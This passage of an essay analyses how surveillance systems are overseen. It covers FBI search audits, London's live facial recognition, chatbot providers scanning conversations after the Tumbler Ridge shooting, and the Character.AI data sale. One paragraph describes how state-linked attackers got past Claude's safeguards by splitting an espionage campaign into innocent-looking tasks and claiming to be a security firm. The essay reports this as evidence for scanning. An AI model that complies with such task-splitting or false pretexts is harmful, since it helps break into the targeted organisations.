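Statistics and logs are the cheapest accountability device and the most likely to outlast public interest, because a computer can produce them automatically. But they are not addressed to anyone in particular. Someone has to read them, and that person may have no power over the operator.

Logs and audits have still exposed a good deal. Search logs presumably helped investigators count the Kentucky officer's alleged searches for his ex-girlfriend's car, and an audit found the false alerts in Los Angeles. The privacy board's staff report shows that "sensitive" FBI searches, which use terms connected with political, media or religious organisations or their prominent members, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. All FBI searches about Americans rose by about a third over the same period, so general growth can't explain the nearly fourfold increase. The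 figures don't show whether the searches were improper, since there could have been more threats against politicians, for example, but an inspector can use them to decide where to look first.

A compliance percentage can be misleading if an operator publishes it without the total, because violations can multiply while the percentage stays the same. The staff report found that 98.5% of the FBI's searches about Americans complied with the rules between April and November 2024. If the same rate held in 2025, about 110 of that year's 7,413 searches broke the rules. At the 2022 volume, the same rate would have produced about 1,800 violations, roughly 16 times as many.

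Logs also record only what the user enters. An officer who searches for his ex-girlfriend's plate and gives "investigation" as the reason leaves an entry that looks like thousands of others. Patterns are harder to disguise, and a simple program could flag any plate that one officer searches more than 20 times in a month. Such a program would have flagged the Kentucky officer very early, but no one was running one.

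The FBI's current practice is closer to that. A supervisor or lawyer must approve a search about an American before it is run, and two audits follow. Government officials told the board's staff that agents had become wary because of the paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear that a mistake would damage their careers. The staff treated this as a possible danger to national security, and it may be one. It is also good evidence that inspection changes behaviour, because agents were reacting to the audits they expected and hardly at all to public opinion. The statistics worked here because they came with reviewers and penalties, whereas many towns with plate readers keep a log but have no one to review it.

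### Can weak oversight be worse than none?

Some critics of monitoring think a weak overseer does harm because it reassures people. A resident who hears that a privacy board supervises the cameras may assume that somebody would step in if the police misused them. If the board has two part-time members and can only write letters, she is wrong and has stopped worrying for a bad reason. Eugene Volokh argues that people infer from a rule's existence that it is probably justified, and his argument would apply to overseers too.

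Politicians cite oversight as a reason to renew surveillance powers. In June 2026 the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) argued for renewal partly because the programme had "more oversight than any other intelligence collection tool in the world". In April, *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, presented the privacy board's staff report as a strong case for reauthorizing the law. Readers who didn't know that the board had only one member would have taken the report for the judgement of a bipartisan panel.

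The harm a weak oversight board does depends on how much public opposition it displaces. If residents are angry and organised, a board without real power might persuade them to stop campaigning, and the town would lose a useful source of warnings about problems. Where residents forgot about the cameras years ago, there is little opposition to lose, and even a weak board may find something. The objection to weak boards is therefore strongest in a system's first year or two, when the operator is most likely to offer a token board as a concession.

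Weak oversight also leaves records and procedures that people can use later. San Diego's ordinance had exceptions, but when the tracking scandal broke, opponents already had a review to attend and councillors already had the power to cancel. Without the ordinance, they would have had to create both while the police and the supplier argued against them. The privacy board couldn't stop searches, but its findings shaped the rules that Congress wrote in 2024.

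That reply assumes that the overseer finds things out for itself. A body that only repeats what the operator tells it gives later critics no new evidence, so the reassurance it provides has no compensating benefit. An overseer's independence should show in whether it has ever published something the operator wanted to keep quiet and whether it can start an inquiry without permission. The privacy board would have passed both tests before 2025. With one member, it couldn't open a new inquiry, so its name on a report is much less reassuring now.

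## AI-enabled monitoring of citizens

A council or watchdog can question a monitoring system only if it knows what the system does, and it usually finds out when the police ask for money or permission to install one. AI weakens that check because an operator can change what existing cameras do by adding software. This also complicates premise 4 of the normalization worry, that AI monitoring will follow the same course as earlier monitoring, because people won't oppose a change they don't notice, which leaves no early opposition to fade.

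### What AI changes

Recording people used to be much cheaper than watching the recordings. Twenty street cameras produce 480 hours of video a day, which would take 60 people working eight-hour shifts to watch. Most footage therefore goes unwatched unless somebody reports a crime, and this has probably protected people's privacy more than many written rules. Software removes most of the cost of watching, because it can compare every face in the 480 hours with a list of wanted people.

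Software can also infer things that nobody stated. A plate reader records that a car passed at 8:40 on a Tuesday. A program might conclude from a year of such records that the driver works nights. The conclusion may be wrong, and the driver can't correct it if she doesn't know about it.

The new use may not need new equipment either. In September 2025 Hammersmith and Fulham, a borough in west London, said that it was adding face recognition to 20 of its street cameras, according to *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026). Zoë Garbett is a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the police to stop using the technology. The announcement gave people a chance to object, but only if they follow council announcements. A camera that gains face recognition may look the same as before, whereas residents of San Diego could at least see the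 new devices on the streetlights and ask what they were.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of cameras and biometric data in England and Wales. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he predicted that face recognition would increasingly become part of existing camera networks, body-worn cameras and drones.

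### How live facial recognition spread in Britain

Live facial recognition is software that compares faces passing a camera with a watchlist in real time. London's Metropolitan Police, the heaviest user in Britain, runs it in these steps:

1. Officers compile a watchlist no more than 24 hours before each deployment. It can include people wanted by the courts and people under court orders, such as some sex offenders.
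2. The software turns each passing face into a set of numbers and scores its similarity to every face on the list.
3. If a score passes a threshold, usually 0.64, the software alerts an officer.
4. The officer looks at the two images and decides whether to stop the person.

A higher threshold would produce fewer false alerts but miss more wanted people. The force says it immediately deletes the data of anyone who doesn't match.

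All police forces in England and Wales can also use retrospective facial recognition, which compares a face from an old recording with police photographs. This makes existing footage more useful without any visible change on the street. French police have been using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters, according to *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), from the surveillance newsletter Crow's Nest.

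The Metropolitan Police first tested live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and began using it operationally in February 2020. By Garbett's count, it deployed the system three times in 2020, 23 times in 2023, 180 times in 2024 and 231 times in 2025. The force mostly used marked vans until late 2025, when it began a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras fixed to street furniture such as lampposts. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), or about one arrest for every 2,700 people.

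The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the pilot with arrests and a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with a year earlier. This is weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime, because crime may also have fallen in places without them. The force nevertheless planned permanent cameras for Oxford Street, one of London's busiest shopping streets, from December 2026.

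Fixed cameras also make the monitoring harder to notice. In a Home Office survey, 29% of people who knew that their local police used face recognition had learned of it from a police van. Garbett says people in Croydon have to infer from the number of officers nearby that a deployment is under way. The police put up signs, but she has seen some that people could read only once they were already in range of the cameras.

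Some elected representatives objected. Newham's council passed a motion in January 2023 asking the police not to use live facial recognition in the borough, but the police have since used it there 31 times. Islington's council passed a similar motion in 2024, and its leader, Kaya Comer-Schwartz, voted for it. She later became London's deputy mayor for policing, and in January 2026 she called live facial recognition "a key part" of the force's work on reducing violence. Her new job may explain her change of position better than habituation does. The mayor's office can question the police about the cameras but leaves deployment decisions to the force. In Bovens's terms, the councils and the mayor could pass judgement but attached no consequences to it.

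### What the surveys found

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, surveyed the public in 2022 and 2024. Large majorities in both surveys thought police face recognition was beneficial, including 91% in 2024. That year 39% were concerned about it, so at least 30% held both views. Concern was much higher among Black (57%) and Asian (52%) respondents.

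Between the two surveys, concern generally rose about the AI uses that both covered, while perceived benefit changed little. People don't seem to have been getting used to AI, although news about chatbots may have made them warier of AI in general.

*Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2025) is the largest survey devoted to the subject. It covers 3,920 people in England and Wales, drawn at random from a standing panel and questioned in January 2025. Of these, 64% supported police use of face recognition, with a margin of error of about two points after weighting, and 11% opposed it. Only 14% supported it strongly.

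The survey also shows how much measured acceptance depends on the question. Respondents read about a police van scanning passers-by for suspects, with an officer checking each match. This was acceptable at least sometimes to 88% of them but always acceptable to only 24%, so the same answers could be cited as evidence of support or of doubt. Acceptance of live facial recognition also varied by place, from 81% at airports to 61% in shopping centres and high streets and 37% on residential streets.

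Support depended heavily on trust in the police. Among people who trusted them completely, 81% were in favour, compared with 30% of those who didn't trust them at all. If people judge the operator as well as the technology, a scandal could change their minds, as happened to some San Diego council members.

Only a quarter of respondents had heard a lot or a fair amount about police face recognition, so a large part of the 64% is probably not endorsement. The survey results give little support to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's view that people worry less as they learn more. Men, Black respondents, graduates, and lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents were more likely than others both to have heard a lot about the technology and to oppose it. People over 55 were also more likely to have heard a lot about it, but not more likely to oppose it. However, the published results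 don't compare informed and uninformed people directly, and the groups may differ in other ways. For example, Black Londoners may know more because the police scan them more. Garbett found that 263 of the force's 443 deployments since 2020 were in wards where the White share of the population was below the London average.

In June 2025, King's College London worked with Liberty, a civil liberties organisation that has campaigned against facial recognition, to survey more than 2,000 adults. The report, *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, describes significant gaps in public knowledge of how little the technology was regulated. Someone who supported the cameras because she assumed a specific law controlled them was endorsing an arrangement that didn't exist. The survey also asked supporters what would make them reconsider, and opponents what would make them more accepting.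 These questions help separate conditional support from indifference, because a person with no view has no conditions to name.

The Metropolitan Police cites much higher support in London, at 85% in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) and around 80% in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. Neither press release identifies the poll, so the difference doesn't show that support fell. In August 2026, Jaffer's *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (2026) reported polling in which a majority of Londoners had concerns, including about errors and racial bias. The findings on support and concerns could both be right, as in the Ada Lovelace and Turing surveys.

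In the Home Office survey, 17% of respondents said they would consider avoiding a public area or spending less time there if they knew police were using live facial recognition in it, and another 4% said they would avoid it completely. Members of ethnic minorities were more likely to give these answers. Such avoidance would be a chilling effect, since most visits to a high street are lawful. Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, told the London Assembly in November 2025 that he would be nervous about chilling effects if he used the cameras at a protest, but that he didn't rule it out.

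### What ten times as many scans would mean

In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned just over three million faces and counted 10 false alerts, or about one for every 300,000 faces. If the force scanned 30 million faces a year at the same error rate, it should expect about 100 false alerts, or two a week. Based on a later figure of 12 false alerts in a year, the estimate would be about 120.

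The share of alerts that are correct depends on how many wanted people walk past. By Garbett's figures, the force arrested 1,130 people after alerts in 2025 and stopped another 925 without taking further action. If the software identified nearly all of them correctly, about 12 alerts in 2,000 were false, or 0.6%. That share wouldn't change if ten times as many scans found ten times as many people on the watchlist. But London has a limited number of wanted people, and the police presumably started where they expected to find the most. If ten times as many scans only doubled correct alerts, to 4,000, while false alerts rose to 120, about 3% of alerts would be false.

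An officer could still rely on most alerts, so the usual warning that a test is useless when its targets are rare doesn't apply here. It applies better to a railway trial by the British Transport Police. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the force spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. The trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. At the Metropolitan Police's error rate, 500,000 scans would produce one or two false alerts, so the railway system was about as accurate, but it found hardly anyone the police wanted.

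Assuming a constant error rate is probably too generous, because the software compares each face with everyone on the watchlist. A list twice as long gives it about twice as many chances to make a mistake, and Garbett found that nearly every watchlist was longer than the one before it. With ten times the scans and a list twice as long, the force should expect about 200 false alerts a year unless it raised the threshold or improved the software.

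False alerts are only part of the burden. Police stopped and then let go 925 people, far more than the dozen whom the software misidentified. Some of the 925 were probably on the watchlist because of a court order and turned out to be obeying it. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven. Checking such people may be a good use of police time, but ten times as many scans could mean thousands more of these stops without raising the false alert rate.

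Eight of the 10 people whom the software falsely flagged were Black. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the Metropolitan Police said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people at risk of a false alert were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of 10 about 5% of the time, compared with about 0.3% if a third were. That share is hard to know because it depends on both who walked past and who was on the watchlist. Independent tests by the National Physical Laboratory found the system balanced by ethnicity at the thresholds the force uses, which suggests that the explanation lies partly in where the police scan and whom they look for. With 100 false alerts a year, the force could no longer attribute a similar imbalance to a small sample.

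None of those 10 alerts led to an arrest, and police spoke to six of the people for less than five minutes each. In an earlier case, in February 2024, officers near London Bridge held Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with an anti-knife-crime group, for 30 minutes after a false match. They let him go when he showed them a photo of his passport.

### A law ten years after the first trial

On 4 November 2026 the British government announced that it would legislate on the use of face recognition and similar technologies by the police and other public bodies. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out the plan. A single independent body would take over the work of several existing overseers and monitor whether police forces comply. In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The police would also have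 to use independently tested tools and follow a statutory code of practice.

If Parliament passes this law, Britain will join San Diego as a counterexample to the claim that missing safeguards are never added later. The government acted even though supporters of the technology outnumbered opponents by almost six to one in its own survey. So legislators can add safeguards without an angry majority.

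A small number of persistent people did press for limits on police facial recognition. In February 2018, the London Assembly's oversight committee asked the mayor to consider suspending the technology until there was a clear legal framework, and Parliament's science committee made a similar call. In 2020, in a case brought by one man, Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the cameras unlawfully, partly because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The High Court later rejected a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy because it found the force's safeguards sufficient. Campaigners kept asking for a law throughout. This fits a modified form of premise 3, in which accountability requires a few people to stay attentive but not the wider public.

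Existing regulators also found problems before any new law. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations, according to Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The forces accepted all of them at least in part. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police had already paused its live deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. Police-patrol oversight therefore did some good while most people knew little about the technology.

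But the delay let the police use live facial recognition in London more than 400 times under rules they had largely written themselves. In 2018 the committee wanted Parliament to decide before the police deployed the technology. By the time of the government's consultation, from December 2025 to February 2026, the police already had vans, fixed cameras and a record of arrests to defend. The government has since spent £11 million on tripling the number of vans in England and Wales. The debate had moved from whether to use the technology to how to use it, as the debate over Stockholm's road charge did after the referendum.

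The European Union provides a rough comparison. Its AI Act became law in 2024, when few European police forces were using live facial recognition. The Act bans police from using it in public places, except for purposes such as finding kidnapping victims, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Ordinary theft isn't on the list, but in London theft and related offences are the most common reason for arrests made with the technology, by Garbett's reading of the force's own report. A British law on the European model would therefore end much of the police's current use of the technology, which makes it harder to pass in 2026 than it would have been in 2018. Timing may not be the only reason Britain and the EU differ, since European legislators may have disliked the technology more to begin with.

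How much the British law will restrict police use of face recognition depends on its details. The government says police should use it only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. Suppose London has nine million people, 10,000 of them on a watchlist, and 5,000 people pass a camera in an afternoon. If wanted people are as likely to pass as anyone else, about five or six of them will. The police could truthfully say that wanted people might be on almost any busy street, so the test would rule out very little unless the law also requires specific intelligence.

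Webster welcomed the plan but asked which oversight mechanisms would be in the law and which in the code of practice, what the tests of necessity and proportionality would look like, and whether the new body would have enough money. The choice between law and code matters because a code is usually easier to change. President Trump disabled the American privacy board by removing members, so British legislators have reason to write the rules on appointing and dismissing the watchdog's leaders into the law. Webster considers the legislation urgent because the technologies are already spreading rapidly.

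The police may also gain from a law. The government describes the present rules as a patchwork, and a clear legal power would make it harder for someone like Thompson to argue that a deployment was unlawful. An official from techUK, which represents technology companies, said clear regulation would be crucial to keeping long-term public support. Safeguards added after a system is already in use can therefore help keep it in place as well as restrain it.

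### Old cameras, new analysis

If people who had got used to ordinary cameras accepted AI cameras just as readily, adding software to an old network would meet little resistance even if everyone knew about it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Eyes on the Road*, tested something close to this. They asked people in China, Europe and the United States about three kinds of traffic camera and analysed 601 responses. Each respondent read about all three, in varying order:

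- a conventional system, in which human operators watch the video;
- an AI system, which detects accidents and violations and identifies information about the vehicles and pedestrians involved;
- an AI system that also shows violators' faces, names and identity numbers on a roadside screen.

The table gives the average acceptance of each system on a scale from one to seven, adjusted for age and gender.

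| System | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI with public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

Chinese, European and American respondents accepted conventional cameras almost equally, although China has far more surveillance. Wang and colleagues suggest that decades of familiarity may have created a shared baseline. Europeans and Americans rated their acceptance of the AI version about a point lower, and also thought it less capable, riskier and less transparent. Chinese respondents rated the two systems about equally.

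The result counts against the idea that people who get used to a camera also get used to whatever is connected to it. It doesn't show that familiarity caused the agreement about conventional cameras, because the survey asked each person only once, and people might accept those cameras because they do less. Greater exposure to AI in daily life may explain the Chinese scores, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but Chinese respondents may also have been more cautious about criticising a state-run system. The survey relied partly on snowball sampling, in which participants pass the survey on to people they know, so none of the three samples represents its region well.

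The survey also told everyone what the software did. Presenting the descriptions side by side drew attention to the difference, whereas a pedestrian sees only a camera on a pole. The one-point drop therefore better indicates how Europeans and Americans might react if they learned that their cameras had changed than how they react when nobody tells them.

### A supplier that refused

A US dispute in early 2026 concerned data analysis that would be even harder to notice. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to give the Defense Department unrestricted access to its technology for military and surveillance purposes. The Trump administration then declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued the government on 9 March.

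Demand Progress, a campaign group that opposes warrantless surveillance, commissioned the firm Data for Progress to poll 1,251 likely voters online from 6 to 8 March. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports that 66% opposed letting the government "force" AI companies to give it "unrestricted access" to analyze Americans' personal data. A smaller majority, 53%, opposed this for military operations.

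Demand Progress, the sponsor, was lobbying Congress on surveillance at the time, so its poll calls for caution. "Force" and "unrestricted" are also unattractive words. A question about letting agencies use AI to search for terrorists in records they lawfully hold would probably have found more support. Approval of the NSA's phone records programme in 2006 varied by 20 points with the wording. The 13-point gap between the two answers is more informative, because both questions came from the same sponsor and concerned unrestricted access. Respondents objected more to the analysis of citizens' data than to military use.

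Anthropic's refusal was a check that didn't depend on the public noticing anything. Before the monitoring begins, a supplier learns what its customer wants to do and can refuse or set conditions in the contract. But this isn't accountability in Bovens's sense, because the government doesn't have to explain its conduct to its software supplier. The government can also punish the company or buy from a competitor, so a condition that only one supplier insists on may only change which company does the analysis.

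The dispute introduced the public to a kind of monitoring that most voters would otherwise have had no occasion to form an opinion on, since agencies can analyse data they already hold without putting up a camera or a sign. The poll therefore offers an early baseline. Even with a Republican president, 52% of Republicans opposed forced access to analyse citizens' data. Asking the same question, word for word, after the next change of president could show whether opposition had faded or had only moved from one party to the other.

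## Overseeing AI by monitoring the people who use it

AI companies also monitor the people who use their products. The simplest way to find out whether somebody is misusing a chatbot is to examine what people type into it, so providers scan conversations, keep logs, check some users' identities and occasionally contact the police. They do this to keep AI under control, but the records are about people, and a software change is enough to make the scanning look for something else.

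### From automated flag to police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out how the maker of ChatGPT handles possible threats of violence:

1. Software examines what users write and how they behave, looking for signs that someone has broken the rules.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged conversation in context, including the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
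3. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria.
4. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

Users can appeal against a ban, but the post mentions no way to appeal against a referral to the police, and a user might learn of the referral only when the police call. OpenAI has treated self-harm differently. In 2025, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, it pointed suicidal users to crisis lines and, out of respect for their privacy, did not automatically refer them to the police.

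In 2025, Anthropic's and Google's policies were more specific about storing data than about giving it to the police. If Anthropic's software flagged a chat, the company could keep the chat for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven. A record that a chat had looked suspicious could therefore remain for five years after the chat was deleted, when nobody could check whether the software had been right. Google warned Gemini chatbot users that human reviewers read some conversations, which it could keep for up to three years, separately from the user's account. Its emergency rule, which covered all its services, let it give information to the authorities if it reasonably believed that this could prevent a death or serious injury.

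### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. The company's software had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities". Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided that the case did not meet its threshold. OpenAI said it had seen no credible or imminent planning.

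Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa. The ministers left the meeting disappointed, and the justice minister threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Two days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Solomon that the company would now report the shooter's account to police. OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for reporting, so a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported. She did not give the date of that change, and OpenAI had not answered Global News' questions about it, according to *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*.

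In March Solomon also asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to involve Canadian experts in reviewing high-risk cases and to apply the new rules to old incidents, according to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*. The second request would have OpenAI report stored conversations to police under a standard that didn't exist when people wrote them.

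There is a good case that OpenAI should have reported the account. Its staff had already read the messages and thought them serious enough for a ban, so a large part of the loss of privacy had already happened. The police could also have compared the messages with whatever else they knew about the attacker, which OpenAI couldn't do. The ban alone did little. O'Leary disclosed that the attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which the company found only after the attacker's name became public.

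The counterargument is that people now judge the reviewers' decision knowing about the attack that followed. In June 2025 the reviewers had one disturbing account among many. Judging their decision fairly would require knowing how many other people OpenAI banned for similar messages and how many of them went on to hurt anyone. OpenAI hasn't given those figures in its letter or its later policy. It is also impossible to say what the police would have done with a tip eight months before the attack.

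### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot in a year and 100 of them are planning an attack. Software flags 90 of the 100, and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, about 100,000 people. Reviewers dismiss 99% of the wrong flags and refer 72 of the 90 real cases to the police. The police receive 1,072 names, 72 of which belong to people planning an attack.

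Suppose that after a public scandal, the company tells its reviewers to refer cases more readily. They refer 81 of the real cases but dismiss only 95% of the wrong flags. The police receive reports on nine more dangerous people and 4,000 more harmless ones. I invented these figures, and real error rates could be much lower, but planned attacks are so rare that even small error rates produce many mistakes. London's face recognition cameras have less of this problem because their watchlists are long.

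A wrong referral can also do more damage than a wrong flag, because it may bring armed officers to someone's home. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it refers threats to police, Futurism suggested that a malicious person could pose as someone else, type threats into ChatGPT and get the victim raided.

Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, takes a cautious approach to referring users to the police. A new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP, and the bill would not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. It exempts private messages between users but not conversations with chatbots, so a threat typed into a large chatbot service could fall under the law's duties even though the same threat sent privately to a friend would not.

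The bill would still require chatbots to detect when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to commit suicide. The chatbot would then have to break off the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The software could do this while generating its reply, without keeping a log or having a person read the messages. But a company that fears a penalty for missing such a message has a reason to collect more data than the law requires. In *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an article for The Epoch Times, a Canadian civil liberties group made a version of this argument and put the maximum penalty at 3% of global revenue.

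The Commission would also serve as a forum, in Bovens's sense, for referrals, with the power to question companies and penalise them. Companies would have to tell it their criteria for contacting the police, how often they did so and in what circumstances. The public version would leave out the circumstances. The bill doesn't require companies to report how many referrals turned out to be mistaken, although regulations could add this.

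That number matters because complaints will mostly be about missed threats. A missed threat can end in a massacre that the whole country hears about, whereas a person whom the police visited because of a short story has good reason to keep quiet. Fire-alarm oversight will therefore push companies to report more people, and only inspecting a sample of referrals would show whether they report too many. Companies face both kinds of pressure in British Columbia. The province's attorney general asked in September for a change to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). Its independent privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case, and in October the company asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging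 B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### What scanning has stopped

The companies' own reports contain the best evidence that scanning works. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scammers, hackers and covert propaganda campaigns. The following month Anthropic reported that it had stopped an espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. They had split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that they worked for a security firm. A reviewer who saw only one of those requests would have had little reason to worry, which is an argument for keeping logs and comparing many requests.

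These reports show that the companies closed accounts. It is harder to tell how much harm they prevented, since an attacker can move to another provider or download a model and run it where nobody is scanning. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they don't disclose in these reports how many innocent users they investigated.

The cases also differ from Tumbler Ridge. Hackers and propagandists leave patterns across many accounts, and a provider can find some of those patterns without reading anyone's personal disclosures. Finding one troubled person who may turn violent means looking at the conversations people most want to keep private. Scanning for individual threats therefore intrudes more on privacy than scanning for organised misuse, and the evidence for it is weaker.

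### Do users know, and do they mind?

The angry reaction to OpenAI's 2025 disclosure suggests that some users hadn't known the company scanned their chats, although people who complain online are a poor sample of users. In a study published in 2025, Jabari Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental health support. Some wrongly believed that the rules protecting what they told a therapist also protected what they told the chatbot, so their lack of concern doesn't show that they approved of monitoring.

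Surveys of attitudes to AI don't show that people grow comfortable as they use it more. The share of American adults who told the Pew Research Center that they had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025. Over the same period, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life barely changed, going from 52% to 50%. But the question was about AI in general, so someone worried about her job would give the same answer as someone worried about her chat history. A survey could test whether users come to accept monitoring by asking the same people every year whether they know that staff may read flagged chats, and whether they mind.

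People seem less worried about monitoring when they use AI than when they answer polls. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. These people may trust the company, have forgotten that it scans conversations, or have nobody else to talk to.

Scanning for threats works only while people remain candid. Users who know about the scanning can avoid the subject, so the more clearly a provider explains it, the fewer threats it may catch. Knowing about it may also deter people who pose no danger, such as a teenager frightened by his own violent thoughts. This chilling effect could leave him without help and the company without a warning. Providers could measure the effect themselves by comparing how often users raised such subjects before and after the news from Tumbler Ridge in February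 2026. They would have to allow for the extra questions about shootings that people ask out of curiosity after a widely reported one.

### Identity checks

The attacker's second account shows why providers want to know who their users are. A ban is only an inconvenience if the banned user can open another account with a new email address. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required some organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before building products on its most advanced models. An identity check would also make it harder to frame somebody by typing threats in their name.

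The drawback of identifying users is that a log of an account's messages becomes a log of a named person's messages. Bill C-34 tries to limit this for the age checks it would require on services that give access to pornography. Companies could use the information only to check age and would have to destroy it afterwards. That rule suits age checks because a provider needs to learn only once whether a user is old enough. It wouldn't work for bans, because the provider has to keep some record of a banned person to recognise her if she comes back.

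### The Character.AI sale

Users can judge a provider's promises about their data only while that provider owns it. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale, including conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), some of the conversations were with "therapist" characters and covered self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money.

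The data in the bankruptcy auction also included the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Such scores are meant to protect people, so auctioning them is an unusual kind of function creep, in which the operator changes as well as the purpose. The attorneys general said that the buyer wouldn't have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could pass the data on without telling users.

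The bankruptcy court could have appointed an independent privacy adviser, as the Justice Department's bankruptcy supervisor and 39 states asked, but the judge only encouraged Character.AI to consider one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was one day old when Character.AI picked it. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that an investment firm was later revealed as its backer.

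Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said the chats would move with the platform so that users could keep their accounts and histories, and that no under-18s' accounts or data would be transferred. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

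The company has a point, because most users would probably be upset to lose their histories, and a sale to somebody who keeps the service running is better than a sale to an advertiser. But it could have asked each user whether to move the account or delete it, which would have separated those who wanted to stay from those who had forgotten they had signed up. The exclusion of minors' data matches one of the coalition's demands, so the coalition's objection may well have had some effect. The objection came from officials who read court filings, so it did not depend on users noticing the sale.

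### Analysing conversations in aggregate

Some monitoring can do without reading individuals' chats. In December 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, which works roughly like this:

1. An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out details that could identify the user.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. The model writes a title and description for each group.
4. The system discards groups with too few people in them, and staff look at what remains.

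Using Clio, staff might learn that many people ask for help with job applications, without seeing anybody's application. Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety software, and found that the software had been flagging harmless requests, including some for help with CVs. An outside inspector could use the same method to look for false flags on a large scale without reading many private conversations.

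Clio can't find a lone attacker because it protects individuals by hiding them. If the system discards groups of fewer than 100 people and 30 people discuss attacking a school, their conversations are either left out of the results or merged into a larger group about violence. When Clio found a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, Anthropic had to trace the group back to the individual accounts to remove them. A provider that wants to act on what it finds must therefore keep some way of tracing conversations to accounts.

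Aggregate results can also harm people whom nobody has identified. A government that learned which towns complain most about the police could send more officers there without knowing any names. A model also still reads every conversation, so users have to trust the operator's account of what happens to them. Deleting the original chats soon after the analysis would prevent anyone from selling or searching them later, but it would destroy the evidence staff need to connect a hacker's innocent-looking requests made over several months.

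## Overseeing AI developers and their models

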